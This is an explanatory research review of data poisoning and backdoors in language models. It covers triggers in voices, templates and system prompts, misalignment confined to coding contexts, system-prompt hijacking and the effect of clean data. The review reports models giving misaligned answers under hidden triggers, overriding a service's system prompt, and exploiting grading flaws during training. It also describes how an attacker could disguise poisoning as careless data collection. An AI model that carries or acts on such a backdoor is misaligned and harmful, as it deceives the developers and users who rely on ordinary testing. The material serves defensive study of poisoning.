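| None | 96.04% | 99.43% |
| Deleting improbable words (ONION) | 95.47% | 99.82% |
| Translating messages into another language and back | 94.83% | 99.61% |
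| Further fine-tuning | 70.64% | 97.00% |
| Storing the weights at lower precision | 87.21% | 98.57% |
| Replacing the names of the roles | 86.18% | 99.95% |
| Rewriting 60% of conversations in another format | 39.14% | 46.32% |

Cleaning the messages fails because rewording the ninth message doesn't change its position in the conversation. Further fine-tuning made a clear difference only for Mistral. Pruning, which removes some of the model's weights, cut the attack's success rate to 52.37% on Llama 2, the only model the method supported. It also lowered the model's score on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of knowledge, from 46.1% to 35.0%.

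Replacing the role names with generic labels barely reduced the attack's success, except on Llama 2, where it fell by about ten points. The other markers and the order of the messages still showed how far the conversation had gone. This suggests that the models had not simply memorised one marker.

The 60% rewriting defence protects the conversations it rewrites almost completely, but it hardly protects the rest. In the rewritten conversations, which had different role names, separators and message boundaries, the backdoor's success rate was only 4.6%. The other 40% kept their original format, and the backdoor still worked in them. If its success rate there was 98%, the average over all conversations would be 0.4 × 98% + 0.6 × 4.6% = 42%, which is within the range in the table.

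Rewriting every conversation brought the success rate below 5%, but MMLU scores fell by 45.9% in the poisoned models and 47.4% in the clean ones. The poisoned models had averaged about 59%, so a relative fall of that size leaves roughly 32%. Guessing among the four options for each question would give 25%. Lu and colleagues conclude that rewriting every conversation is not a practical defence.

The damage also makes the result harder to interpret. They take the low success rate as confirmation that the backdoor relies on cues in the original template, and the contrast between the two formats supports this. But the model has lost most of its ability to answer multiple-choice questions, and it may have lost the planted behaviour for the same reason. A stronger test would use an unfamiliar format that the model could still handle well.

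### A trigger in the speaker's voice

Speech models receive information that a transcript leaves out, such as the sound of the speaker's voice. In *You Are the Trigger*, Krčo, Dodd and colleagues (2026) trained speech models to misbehave when the audio contains a particular person's voice, whatever that person says. In the simplest case, the model outputs a fixed phrase instead of the transcript.

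Whisper-medium, a speech-recognition model from OpenAI, did this for 90.2% of the target's recordings and 1.7% of other people's. For Nvidia's Parakeet, the rates were 97.0% and 0%. The attack used only two minutes of the target's real speech, plus 18 minutes of synthetic imitation. It was less reliable for four other targets, with average success rates on Whisper-medium between 49.9% and 67.7%. Similar voices could also activate it. For one target, the voices closest to hers did so in 10.9% of recordings.

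The customer's voice counts as form rather than content because anyone could say the same words. But it is not part of the conversation's structure, and a text-only chat model would never receive it. A chat template gives every customer the same "user" role, so it records that a customer is speaking but not which one. A person reading the transcripts could count the turns but could not recognise the voice.

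Krčo and colleagues assume that the attacker controls the fine-tuning. They first train the model to tell speakers apart and then to link one voice to the planted output. For a fixed phrase, skipping the first stage made little difference to the success rate. With the same total amount of training, Whisper-medium reached 84.9% from the altered transcripts and clean recordings alone, compared with 83.5% from both stages. But skipping the first stage raised false activation from zero to 2.5% and led to more transcription errors.

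This suggests that someone who contributes recordings might be able to plant such a trigger, although the researchers also chose the mixture of data and the length of training. The first stage mattered much more when the model had to reverse the meaning of the target's sentences by adding or removing "not", which worked 35.0% of the time with both stages and 12.6% without the first.

Further training on clean speech removed the backdoor from Whisper-medium. Success fell to 2.3% or less for the two targets tested, even when the new data contained none of the target's speech. The backdoor was more persistent in Qwen2.5-Omni, a language model that takes audio directly. After training on clean speech from an unrelated collection, the 3-billion-parameter version still responded to the targets 32.5% of the time on average, down from 46.5%. For one of the two targets, only clean data that included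 her own voice removed the backdoor.

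## Can a system prompt or answer template act as a trigger?

A system prompt or answer template often stays the same across thousands of training examples, while turn numbers and voices change from one conversation to the next. For example, a company may start every record with the same instruction, or a set of exam questions may ask for every answer in the same layout. This text has a meaning, but a model can also use it just to tell which part of the dataset an example came from.

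### Why repeated text makes a good condition

If two hundred differently worded complaints about late parcels share a system prompt, the same string precedes every reply, and training on each example strengthens the link between the prompt and the reply. The same prompt can also precede a question about kettles or history, so a behaviour linked to it can appear in conversations on any subject.

People who check training data have little reason to reread a line they have already seen in the first few records. Sometimes the line isn't in the file. Qwen2.5's chat template, for example, inserts a default system prompt when a record has none.

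Riché and nielsrolf (2026) warn in *Conditionalization confounds inoculation prompting results* that a fixed system prompt, particular formatting tokens or a repeated phrase can make a model learn a behaviour only when that feature is present, although researchers expected it to learn the behaviour in general.

A small calculation shows why training on mixed data favours this. Suppose the kitchenware shop has 1,000 conversations. A contractor supplied 200 of them, all with German replies and the same system prompt. The other 800 have English replies and no system prompt. Consider only the part of the loss that comes from the choice of language. A model that ignores the system prompt can do no better than give German a probability of 0.2 every time, which makes its average loss

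$$-(0.2\ln 0.2 + 0.8\ln 0.8) \approx 0.50$$

A model that uses German only after the contractor's system prompt can bring this loss close to 0. If all 1,000 conversations had German replies, the model could reach 0 by always answering in German, so learning the condition would not reduce the loss further. When the dataset also contains English replies, learning the condition can reduce the loss by up to 0.33 if 90% of the replies are German, and by up to 0.20 if only 5% are.

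### Insecure code mixed with ordinary chat

In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) mixed the insecure code that causes emergent misalignment with everyday chat requests answered by GPT-4.1, in proportions from 0% to 100% insecure code. They fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on each mixture and asked the models the eight open-ended questions from the original work, 100 times each.

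The model answered the same questions, such as how to make money quickly, once without a system prompt and once with a system prompt that told it to write its answer inside a code-like template, as text assigned to a variable. The system prompt did not ask for anything harmful. Since the questions were the same, any difference in the answers came from the added prompt.

| Insecure code in the data | GPT-4o, no system prompt | GPT-4o, code-like template | GPT-4.1, no system prompt | GPT-4.1, code-like template |
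|---|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | at most 0.4% | 22.3% | at most 2.1% | 31.2% |
| 90% | at most 0.4% | 25.0% | at most 2.1% | 43.3% |

A developer who asked only the standard questions would have found little wrong with any of these models, even those trained on 90% insecure code. With the template, models trained on as little as 5% insecure code gave misaligned answers.

GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers with the same system prompt, so the template alone did not cause the misalignment. Under the template, the average rate of misaligned answers rose steadily from a control with no insecure code as the share of insecure code in the mixture increased. DeepSeek-V3.1, a model from another company, showed the same pattern.

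In the original work, GPT-4o trained only on insecure code gave misaligned answers 20% of the time, and 65% of the time when the prompts suggested a coding context. The misalignment was therefore linked to coding before ordinary chat was mixed into the training data. Mixing removed almost all the misalignment on standard questions, but the model still gave misaligned answers about 25% of the time under the template. The two experiments used different coding cues, so the fall from 65% to about 25% only roughly measures how much mixing helped in coding contexts.

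Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning on bad data changes the model's general tendencies and also teaches it tendencies specific to the training context. Ordinary chat mostly counteracts the general change. This fits the shop calculation, in which a model gains from separating two kinds of data as soon as both are present.

The average rises steadily, but the pattern differs greatly between questions. When the researchers asked GPT-4o what it would wish for, the misalignment rate under the template peaked at an intermediate share of insecure code and fell at higher shares. To check this, they trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals for the peak and the low point did not overlap. Removing some of the insecure code could therefore increase misalignment on some questions.

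Various coding cues could trigger the misalignment, not just one exact string. The system prompt shared only some elements with the insecure code examples. The researchers also put questions inside the skeleton of a web application, asked the model to answer by filling in blanks in a piece of code, or added a note that the user was a professional Python programmer. All three raised the misalignment rate in GPT-4o, but the two templates tended to raise it more than the note.

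The note mentions programming without changing the layout, so its weaker effect suggests that layout contributes to the effect beyond the subject matter. But all these cues relate to code, so they don't show whether an equally unusual layout from another field, such as a legal form, would have the same effect.

An earlier experiment depended less on subject matter. In the FAR.AI talk *Emergent Misalignment*, one of the researchers describes telling a model to be evil and having it generate lists of numbers. The team then deleted the instruction and trained a model on the lists. That model gave misaligned answers to questions formatted like the number data, although the lists were not obviously related to the questions.

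### The same layout with a different subject

Insecure code differs from ordinary chat in both subject and layout. Dubiński and colleagues created a dataset in which only the subject differed. It contained 3,000 recipes for fish and seafood dishes, each with a poisonous ingredient, and 3,000 safe recipes for other dishes. In every example, a user asked for a recipe and received one in the usual layout. The researchers trained models on mixtures with 10%, 20% or 30% fish recipes.

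They then tested the models on the eight standard questions and on versions that mentioned fish or the sea. With 20% fish recipes, GPT-4o gave misaligned answers 8.7% of the time when the user was bored on a fishing trip, 4.3% when the user wanted to make money quickly in the maritime industry, and 1.4% when the user was planning a seafood dinner with historical figures. It gave no misaligned answers to the ordinary versions of these questions. It also matched the original GPT-4o's score on TruthfulQA, a test of truthful answers, so it had not simply become less accurate.

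A subject can therefore act as a condition without any difference in form. The rates are lower than the 22.3% that GPT-4o reached under the code-like template with the same share of bad data, but that doesn't mean form is a stronger trigger. Poisonous recipes may cause less misalignment than insecure code whatever the condition. The fish figures also come from three selected questions, while the 22.3% is an average over all eight. A direct comparison would use the same harmful recipes twice, once only for fish dishes and once for dishes of every kind, in an unusual layout.

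The condition was also less clear-cut in GPT-4.1. Dubiński and colleagues report in their main results that ordinary questions produced no misaligned answers at any share of fish recipes, but their detailed results show that GPT-4.1 gave some even at 10%, and more as the share rose. This may have happened because the two kinds of recipe are harder for the model to tell apart than code and chat are.

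### Harmless training afterwards

A developer who discovers a misaligned model might try to repair it with further training on good data. Dubiński and colleagues tested this by fine-tuning GPT-4o first on insecure code and then on 100, 1,000 or 10,000 harmless chat examples. After 10,000 chat examples, the model gave almost no misaligned answers to the standard questions. With the code-like template, the rate was 0.41%, about ten times as high, and the misaligned answers were concentrated in two of the eight questions.

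The difference from the original GPT-4o, which gave no misaligned answers under the template, is real but small. Three models each gave 100 answers to each of eight questions, so 0.41% is about ten answers in 2,400. The developer would have repaired nearly all of the misaligned behaviour, including most of what appeared under the template, even though the chat data did not contain that template.

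The order of training seems to matter a lot. With 6,000 insecure code examples and 10,000 chat examples, insecure code makes up 37.5% of the data. When Dubiński and colleagues mixed the two kinds of data at a share like this, the average rate under the template was between 22.3% and 25.0%. Training on the chat data afterwards instead left less than a fiftieth of that rate. The mixed datasets may have differed in size, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large a gap.

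The calculation for the shop suggests a reason. In a mixture, the model trains on insecure code and chat together and can lower its loss by telling them apart. In the second stage of the sequence, it trains only on chat, so nothing maintains the behaviour linked to code. No one has tested this explanation directly.

The small amount of misalignment left in GPT-4o may also underestimate the problem in larger training programmes. Dubiński and colleagues cite research at Anthropic in which a model became misaligned after learning to exploit flaws in its tasks during reinforcement learning, which rewards successful results. Safety training on chat-like prompts removed the misalignment from chat-like tests, but up to 70% of it remained on tests where the model acted as an agent, using tools to carry out tasks. This case shows that misalignment can persist in a particular context, but it does not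 isolate the effect of format, because agent tasks differ from chat in purpose as well as layout.

### Fixed instructions as planted triggers

In the mixing experiments, the condition formed without anyone choosing it. Researchers have also planted triggers made of fixed instructions.

Dubiński and colleagues retested a backdoor of this kind from Betley and colleagues. The training set had 90 examples in which the user asked a personal question and the answer matched Adolf Hitler's biography, for example by naming Wagner as a favourite composer. All 90 included the same instruction to put the answer between two markers. The other 3,000 examples were ordinary questions and answers.

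When prompts included the formatting instruction, the fine-tuned GPT-4.1 answered "Hitler" 31% of the time when asked its name and gave misaligned answers to 11% of the standard questions. Without the instruction, it behaved normally. The 90 examples made up under 3% of the data, and many of their answers would look harmless to a reviewer who read them separately.

Other text in the prompt could strengthen or cancel this trigger. A system prompt that asked the model to be funny when role-playing raised the rate from 31% to 69%, while one that asked it to adopt an unexpected character lowered it to zero. An attacker who relies on an answer template therefore can't be sure it will work under every service's system prompt, and a tester who tries only one system prompt could miss the backdoor.

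In *Benign Reinforcement Learning Can Amplify Latent Backdoors*, Lai, Carlini and colleagues (2026) compared nine trigger phrases. For each phrase, they poisoned a separate copy of Qwen3-8B to make an unwanted call to an outside service when the phrase appeared in the user's message. The most selective triggers were fixed instructions and headings that datasets repeat across questions, such as a request to reply with a single letter.

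With these phrases, the models showed the behaviour on 94–95% of inputs that contained the trigger and 0–18% of those that didn't. With short medical phrases, such as one about a patient arriving at an emergency department, the models showed the behaviour on 28–29% of inputs without the trigger. This is close to the 32% for a model poisoned without any trigger, so the medical phrases hardly restricted the behaviour.

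Some of the instruction phrases were also less precise than they appear from the range. If answers were independent, a tester who sent 20 unrelated requests would have a 98% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once at a false activation rate of 18%. Ordinary testing would miss only triggers near the bottom of the range.

Lai and colleagues suggest that a phrase's length matters more than its rarity, because the medical phrases were short and failed even though they were rare. But length can't be the whole explanation, because one of the selective triggers was only the heading of a list of answer options, about as short as the medical phrases.

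Position and layout may also have helped. Instructions and headings appear in predictable places, while medical phrases occur within descriptions that vary from patient to patient. The nine phrases differed in length, position, layout and subject at once, so we can't tell from the comparison which of these mattered. Using the same medical phrase as a fixed heading in one dataset and within sentences in another would separate the effect of its position from that of its meaning.

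A trigger can also reduce the amount of poisoned data an attacker needs. Qwen3-8B learned the behaviour from 40 to 45 poisoned examples when they contained a trigger, but needed about 3,000 without one to reach a similar level. Lai and colleagues propose that the model has a habit of answering directly, which a poison without a trigger has to overcome for every input, while a triggered one has to overcome it only for the few inputs that contain the phrase. Without a trigger, the clean examples also contradict the poisoned ones, because the model has no cue for when each behaviour is appropriate.

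If a planted behaviour helps the model earn rewards, later reinforcement learning on clean data can make it frequent, even if it was almost undetectable after fine-tuning.

### Overriding a service's system prompt

A backdoor can also make a model ignore its system prompt. Suppose the kitchenware shop's system prompt tells the assistant to discuss only the shop's products. A customer who knew the trigger could still get help with history homework, while the assistant would refuse the same request from anyone else.

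*System Prompt Hijacking via Permutation Triggers in LLM Supply Chains* (Yan, Cheng and colleagues, 2025) tested this kind of backdoor in eight models. The attack succeeded 93.71% of the time on average, and the models behaved normally on 98.14% of inputs without the trigger. Asking a model to ignore its system prompt usually failed.

The backdoor also survived further fine-tuning by the service. In the five models that Yan and colleagues studied most closely, success rates after clean fine-tuning ranged from 82% to 100%, depending on the model and the system prompts, and some were higher than before. The researchers think a rule to answer whenever the trigger appears is simpler than rules about which questions are allowed, so the model retains it more easily.

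Their attacker supplies the original model, so these rates are more relevant to the risk for a company that builds a service on someone else's model than to the risk from data contributors. The company's system prompt may work in every ordinary test and still fail to restrict a customer who has the trigger.

### Planted or accidental

A system prompt or template may act as a trigger because an attacker chose it, or because a batch of bad data happened to share that format. The same measurements can fit both explanations.

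The mixing experiments are the clearest evidence that triggers can arise by accident. When Dubiński and colleagues combined two existing datasets, code-like layout became a condition for misalignment, although nobody had designed it as one. Murray and colleagues studied larger training programmes and found, besides the accidental links in Tülu 3, similar unintended behaviours in Claude 4.5, GPT-5.1, Grok 4.1 and Gemini 3. The evidence that format caused the behaviour is much stronger for Tülu 3, because the developers of the other four models have not published their training data. Murray and colleagues did not study emergent misalignment. Their results make it plausible that bad examples in a large dataset could be hidden behind a shared format, but do not show how often this happens.

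Planted triggers were more reliable in these experiments. The best phrases tested by Lai and colleagues worked on about 95% of inputs, while the code-like template produced misaligned answers 22% to 31% of the time in models trained on 20% insecure code. Much of that gap may come from the different behaviours being triggered, since a call to an outside service is one specific action and emergent misalignment is a general tendency. The accidental trigger was also broader, with several kinds of coding context activating it, so a tester would be more likely to find it without knowing the training data.

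A contributor who deliberately exploited the accidental process might need to supply only bad examples in one distinctive layout. The rest of the dataset would provide clean examples in other layouts, so the model could learn to associate the distinctive layout with the bad behaviour. The result would look like careless data collection, and even a developer who found the behaviour and the examples that caused it might be unable to tell whether anyone had intended it.

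The developer can look for both kinds of trigger by repeating safety tests under each system prompt and answer layout that recurs in the training data. For a dataset with 12 such formats, asking eight questions 100 times in each would take 9,600 answers, far fewer than a search for a pair of trigger words would need. The tests should also cover any instructions that the developer added as a defence, since inoculation prompts can become triggers too. A company that received only the finished model would have to guess the formats. A clean result on standard questions would give it little reassurance, because the models trained on 90% insecure code also did well on those.

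## Does adding clean data weaken a poison or strengthen it?

Mixing insecure code with ordinary chat confined most of the resulting misalignment to coding prompts, and adding more chat reduced misalignment on average. This fits the common expectation that clean data weakens a poison by giving the model more normal behaviour to learn from. But three studies published between October 2025 and November 2026 have conflicting results on what clean data does.

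Souly, Rando and colleagues found that adding clean data makes almost no difference, because an attack's success depends on the number of poisoned examples (*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*). Draganov, Dur and colleagues found that success depends on the percentage of the data that is poisoned, so clean data weakens the poison (*Phantom Transfer*, 2026). Clarke and colleagues found that clean data can create a backdoor that the poisoned examples do not produce on their own.

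### Number or percentage

Souly and colleagues first trained models of 600 million to 13 billion parameters from scratch, giving the larger ones proportionally more text. In every case, 250 poisoned documents were enough to make the model produce gibberish after a trigger, even though they made up 0.00016% of the largest model's training tokens. The attack failed with 100 documents.

Fine-tuning followed the same pattern. In a test like the kitchenware shop's German backdoor, the researchers fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo on short English answers to general questions. The poisoned examples had a trigger after the question and a German translation as the answer. The success rate passed 80% somewhere between 50 and 90 poisoned examples, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. A formula they fitted to these results implies that a dataset a hundred times larger needs only about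 a sixth more poisoned examples to reach 80%.

The number of poisoned examples needed depends on the training settings. In datasets of 1,000 examples, it rose from 20 to 90 when the researchers cut the learning rate to a sixteenth. Anthropic, which took part in the study, limits the finding to simple backdoors that trigger low-stakes behaviours. *Non-omniscient backdoor injection with one poison sample* (Peinemann, 2025) proves that one poisoned example can be enough in linear models and two-layer neural networks.

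Draganov and colleagues studied a poison without a trigger. They told one model to love Catholicism and keep its answers short, had it answer everyday instructions, and removed the answers that referred to Catholicism. A second model trained on the remaining answers often named Catholicism when asked for its favourite religion. Doubling the dataset from 2,000 poisoned and 3,000 clean examples to 4,000 and 6,000, which kept the poisoned share at 40%, did not make the poison more potent.

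This comparison is weaker evidence than it seems, because both datasets may have had little effect. When the researchers trained a model on 5,000 poisoned answers to open-ended requests, it named Catholicism more than half the time. But their 2026 blog post, *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning*, reports that a dataset of half such answers and half clean examples had no effect. Dilution clearly weakened the poison, but the percentage of poisoned examples alone may not have determined how much. Clarke and colleagues cite a similar result from an earlier experiment, where taking a quarter of the data from an unbiased model nearly eliminated a hidden preference.

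All these results come from mixing clean examples with poisoned ones. Clean training after the poisoning can weaken even a backdoor with a trigger. When Souly and colleagues put all the poisoned examples at the start of fine-tuning, later training on 100,000 clean examples reduced the backdoor's success rate almost to zero. The same amount of clean data had little effect when they mixed it with the poisoned examples.

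### A poison that works only when diluted

The third result comes from the experiment in which the model learned to answer Michael in German from number lists generated by a German-speaking copy of Qwen3-8B. Clarke and colleagues kept the same 5,000 poisoned lists and added more and more clean ones. The share of German answers to Michael rose from 0% to 72.0%, while the controls stayed at 0%.

A larger dataset also means more training steps, which could have explained the increase. The researchers therefore trained models on poisoned lists alone for about as many steps as the largest mixture:

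| Training data | Training steps | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|---|
| 5,000 poisoned lists | about 400 | 0% |
| 5,000 poisoned lists, trained for longer | 8,210 | 0% |
| 100,000 poisoned lists | 7,820 | at most 4.0% |
| 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists | 8,210 | 72.0% |

Neither more training nor twenty times as many poisoned lists had a comparable effect. The model in the third row gave its few German answers about as often for names that never appeared in training as for Michael, so it had not learned the trigger. Repetition was not necessary either, since a model that saw 50,000 poisoned and 1,000,000 clean lists once each answered Michael in German 84.0% of the time.

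In another series, Clarke and colleagues kept the dataset at 30,000 lists and changed the poisoned share. The rate was 0% with no poison, reached 58.7% when 30% of the lists were poisoned, and fell back to 0% when all of them were. The position and height of the peak are uncertain, because in a second set of runs the rate at 30% was 36.7% and the peak came at 35%. But the rate rose and then fell in both sets, and also with Spanish, French and a second model, Google's Gemma 3 4B.

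### Bird names and handwritten digits

Number lists written by a copy of the same model are an unusual poison because they pass on a behaviour that no reader can see in them. Clarke and colleagues tested whether the effect depended on this by using bird names from an 1838 book. Earlier research had found that training a model on the book's obsolete names can make it answer unrelated questions as if it were still the 19th century.

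In the poisoned examples, a user called Michael asked for a bird and got an obsolete name, while in the clean examples James or Alice got a current name from the same book. When the models were trained on 600 poisoned examples alone, at most 10.0% of their answers to Michael sounded as if they came from the 19th century. Adding 20,000 clean examples raised the rate to 71.9% for Qwen3-8B and 77.3% for Gemma. Longer training did not explain the rise, because Gemma reached only 7.7% after the same number of steps on a dataset of the same size with just 100 poisoned examples.

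These rates are too high because the automatic judge counted too many answers. A human rater found a consistent 19th-century voice in only 55.5% of the Gemma answers that the judge had counted, and many of the others had only scattered old-fashioned fragments. If the same share applied to the 77.3%, the true rate would be about 43%, still far above the rate without clean data.

The researchers also tested a small image classifier, which shows the effect of clean data most clearly. The poisoned images were handwritten digits from 0 to 4 with a white patch in one corner and the label 7. Every training set also had correctly labelled images of 5, 6, 8 and 9. With 500 poisoned images, the patch made the network classify 9.8% of the test images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 as 7. Adding 9,000 clean images of the digits 0 to 4 raised this to 60.5%, but adding 9,000 images of 5, 6, 8 and 9 instead lowered it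 to 6.2%, so the effect depended on which digits were added. Because all runs had the same number of steps, the network with the added images of 0 to 4 learned the backdoor better even though it trained on each poisoned image about 8 times instead of 38.

On the digits 0 to 4, the kind that was poisoned, clean data made an existing behaviour more selective. The patch almost always made the network classify these digits as 7, with or without clean images, but without clean images the network also classified 83.5% of them as 7 when they had no patch. In the same network, clean data created the backdoor on digits that were never poisoned.

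### Clean data that resembles the poison

To find out which clean data works, Clarke and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on 10,000 poisoned number lists and 20,000 other examples. They replaced some or all of the clean lists with general instructions from Alpaca:

| The 20,000 other examples | German answers to Michael |
|---|---|
| Clean number lists | 33.6% |
| Half clean lists, half instructions answered by the original model | 28.4% |
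| Half clean lists, half instructions with Alpaca's own answers | 10.4% |
| Instructions only | 0.0% |

General instructions did not strengthen the poison by themselves. They also did not cancel the effect of the clean lists, but without a comparison with 10,000 poisoned and 10,000 clean lists, it is hard to tell how much of the drop came from having fewer lists.

To test how much of the effect the layout of the clean answers could produce, the researchers replaced the clean lists with random numbers in the same layout. Gemma then answered Michael in German 38% to 46% of the time, compared with 88% to 98% with lists from the original model and 0% with poison alone. The random numbers therefore produced almost half of the effect in Gemma. Qwen3-8B showed no consistent increase with random numbers, so the layout was not enough for that model.

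In the bird experiment, every clean answer was a bird name in the same layout, but the choice of birds still mattered. With 200 poisoned examples in a dataset of 5,000, the rate for Qwen3-8B was 39.8% when the clean answers were other birds from the old book. The rate was 60.1% when the clean answers were modern names for the birds in the poisoned answers, and 77.5% after the researchers corrected errors in the list. General instructions again had no effect, with a rate of at most 0.5%.

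Clean data helped more consistently across tasks when the poison was more varied. In one experiment, the poisoned examples were small tasks in which the assistant exploited the stated grading rule, under a system prompt that asked it to do so. With poison alone, 6.7% of the model's answers to general questions were misaligned under that system prompt. Adding clean answers to the same kind of task raised the rate to 15.7%. The rate was 9.7% with Alpaca data, 8.8% with programming instructions and 6.0% with mathematics problems. Before training, it was already 4.3%, so the smaller differences may be noise.

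These experiments do not separate format from task, because replacing number lists with Alpaca changes both what the user asks for and how the answer looks. A better test would keep the request to continue a list but have the clean answers write the numbers out in a sentence, or keep the list layout but ask for something other than numbers. So far, the evidence supports the claim that clean data works best when it matches both task and format, but not a claim about format alone.

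The clean examples must also differ from the poisoned ones in the trigger and the behaviour, but look like them in every other way. When Clarke and colleagues removed the names from all the examples, the German rate fell to 0% in all nine settings they tried, including some where it had been above 90%.

### A regression with two features

Clarke and colleagues explain the effect with ridge regression, a method that fits weights to data while penalising large weights. A small version with invented numbers shows how it works. Each training example has a task feature, which is 3 for any request to continue a list, and a trigger feature, which is 1 if the user is called Michael and 0 otherwise. The task feature is larger because the whole request and the layout of the answer signal the task, while the trigger is a single name. The target is 1 for answers from the German-speaking copy and 0 for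 answers from the ordinary model. With $n_p$ poisoned and $n_c$ clean examples and a penalty of 1, the regression chooses the two weights that minimise

$$n_p(1 - 3\beta_{\text{task}} - \beta_{\text{trig}})^2 + n_c(3\beta_{\text{task}})^2 + \beta_{\text{task}}^2 + \beta_{\text{trig}}^2$$

Setting the derivatives to zero gives two equations:

$$(9n_p + 9n_c + 1)\,\beta_{\text{task}} + 3n_p\,\beta_{\text{trig}} = 3n_p$$

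$$3n_p\,\beta_{\text{task}} + (n_p + 1)\,\beta_{\text{trig}} = n_p$$

For 100 poisoned examples, the solutions are:

| Clean examples | Task weight | Trigger weight |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.300 | 0.100 |
| 1 | 0.157 | 0.524 |
| 10 | 0.030 | 0.902 |
| 1,000 | 0.000 | 0.989 |

An everyday question from Michael contains the trigger but not the task, so the model's tendency to answer it in German equals the trigger weight. That weight rises from about 0.10 with poison alone to 0.99 with 1,000 clean examples added.

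With poison alone, the task and the trigger always occur together, so any weights that satisfy $3\beta_{\text{task}} + \beta_{\text{trig}} = 1$ fit the data perfectly, and the regression picks the pair with the smallest penalty. Relying on the trigger alone requires a trigger weight of 1, which gives a penalty of 1. A task weight of 0.3 and a trigger weight of 0.1 give a penalty of only 0.09 + 0.01 = 0.10, so the task accounts for nine tenths of the predicted German. That solution fits badly once clean examples are added, because a task weight of 0.3 predicts 0.9 for each of them when the right answer is 0, which leaves only the trigger to explain the German.

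The full model allows features of any size and clean data that matches the poison only partly:

$$L = \frac{1}{1 + \dfrac{c}{n_p} + \dfrac{c}{a + q\,n_c}}$$

*L* is the share of the behaviour that the model shows on everyday prompts with the trigger. The constant *a* is the penalty divided by the square of the task feature, and *c* is the penalty divided by the square of the trigger feature. *q* measures how closely the clean data matches the poisoned data, from 0 for unrelated data to 1 for the same requests without the trigger. The small version has *a* = 1/9, *c* = 1 and *q* = 1. With no clean data, the formula gives 1/(1 + 0.01 + 9), or 0.10, as before. If *q* is 0, *L* stays at 0.10 however much clean data is added, which matches the failure of general instructions.

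The small version understates how much clean data is needed, since one clean example already raises the trigger weight above 0.5. Clarke and colleagues illustrate their model with *a* = 50 and *c* = 1,500. With these values and 5,000 poisoned examples, *L* is 0.03 without clean data, 0.63 with 5,000 clean examples and 0.76 with 100,000. They chose the constants to show the shape of the curve and did not estimate them from the experiments, so the fact that 0.76 is close to the observed 72.0% is little evidence for the model.

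Measurements inside the fine-tuned models support the explanation more directly. The researchers identified the direction in which Qwen3-8B's activations move when a system prompt asks for German, then measured how far fine-tuning had moved them in that direction. The system prompt itself moves them 736 units. Training on 100,000 poisoned lists alone moved them 100 units for prompts with Michael and 51 for prompts with other names. With 5,000 poisoned and 100,000 clean lists, the shift was 600 units for Michael, and the activations for other names hardly moved towards German. The poison alone had pushed the model slightly towards German for all names, as the regression predicts, but the regression does not explain why the push was about twice as large for Michael.

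### How the three results could fit together

The three studies differ in ways that could account for much of their disagreement:

| Study | Trigger | Behaviour visible in the training answers | Test prompts resemble the training prompts | Effect of more clean data |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Souly and colleagues | yes | yes | yes | little |
| Draganov and colleagues | no | no | mostly | weakens |
| Clarke and colleagues, number lists | yes | no | no | strengthens, then levels off |

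The trigger probably explains why percentage matters in *Phantom Transfer*. Without a trigger feature, the small regression has only the task weight left, and its prediction for prompts of the trained kind is

$$3\beta_{\text{task}} = \frac{9n_p}{9(n_p + n_c) + 1} \approx \frac{n_p}{n_p + n_c}$$

This is the poisoned share of the data, which is 0.40 for both 2,000 poisoned examples out of 5,000 and 4,000 out of 10,000. A reader's comment on *Phantom transfer and the basic science of data poisoning* makes the same point, that clean examples counteract a broad change in behaviour but cannot counteract a response to a rare trigger that never appears in them.

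The near-constant number of poisoned examples fits the same model once there is enough contrast. As clean data grows, *L* approaches $1/(1 + c/n_p)$, which depends only on the number of poisoned examples. In the small version with 100 poisoned examples, the trigger weight is 0.989 with 1,000 clean examples and 0.990 with 100,000. Souly and colleagues' fine-tuning data always contained plenty of contrast. In the German test, the clean examples were questions of the same kind with English answers. In another test, where the trigger made the model comply with harmful requests, every poisoned example had a counterpart without the trigger that ended in a refusal. Their poisoned pretraining documents also supplied some contrast, because each began with normal text before the trigger.

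Clarke and colleagues observed this plateau too. With 1,500 poisoned lists, the highest rate of German output in each run was between 42% and 62% for every amount of clean data they tried, up to 400,000 lists. With 100,000 clean lists, 400 poisoned ones had no effect, 500 produced German 18.0% of the time, and 5,000 produced it 72.0% of the time. On their own, these experiments suggest that the poison's effect depends on the number of poisoned examples.

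Whether a backdoor needs clean data seems to depend more on how closely the test resembles the training than on whether a reader can see the behaviour in the training answers. The mislabelled digits were plainly visible, but clean data still created the backdoor on other digits, while on the poisoned kind it only made the backdoor more selective. Clarke and colleagues found that a backdoor trained on openly risky financial advice did not need clean data. Adding clean data left the misalignment under the trigger unchanged or made it slightly stronger. Training on only 200 examples of the risky advice, with a system prompt as the trigger, misaligned at least 44% of the model's answers under that prompt. General questions are much closer to requests for financial advice than to lists of numbers, so the model could carry the behaviour over without clean examples for contrast. But nobody has varied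 the trigger, the visibility of the behaviour and the choice of test within one experiment, so this explanation rests on comparing studies that also differ in models and training settings.

### What the regression leaves unexplained

According to the formula, no amount of poison works without contrasting data. Gemma was an exception, since its highest German rate averaged 76.0% with 100,000 poisoned lists and no clean ones, while Qwen3-8B's rate never exceeded 4.0%. But Qwen3-8B did learn from 30,000 poisoned lists alone, reaching German rates of 28% to 70%, when the researchers added the name Michael to the requests after the German-speaking copy had written its lists. The regression treats these lists the same as the others.

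The formula also predicts that more examples of both kinds always strengthen the poison. But in an experiment with lists from a misaligned model, the misalignment rate was 70% with about 4,700 poisoned and 95,300 clean lists, and only 26% with 150,000 of each. The predicted peak is wrong too. For a dataset of fixed size, the formula predicts that the poison is strongest when the poisoned share is $\sqrt{q}/(1+\sqrt{q})$, which is 50% for a perfect match ($q = 1$). A peak at 30% implies that $q$ is only 0.18, even though Clarke and colleagues built the clean and poisoned requests from the same parts.

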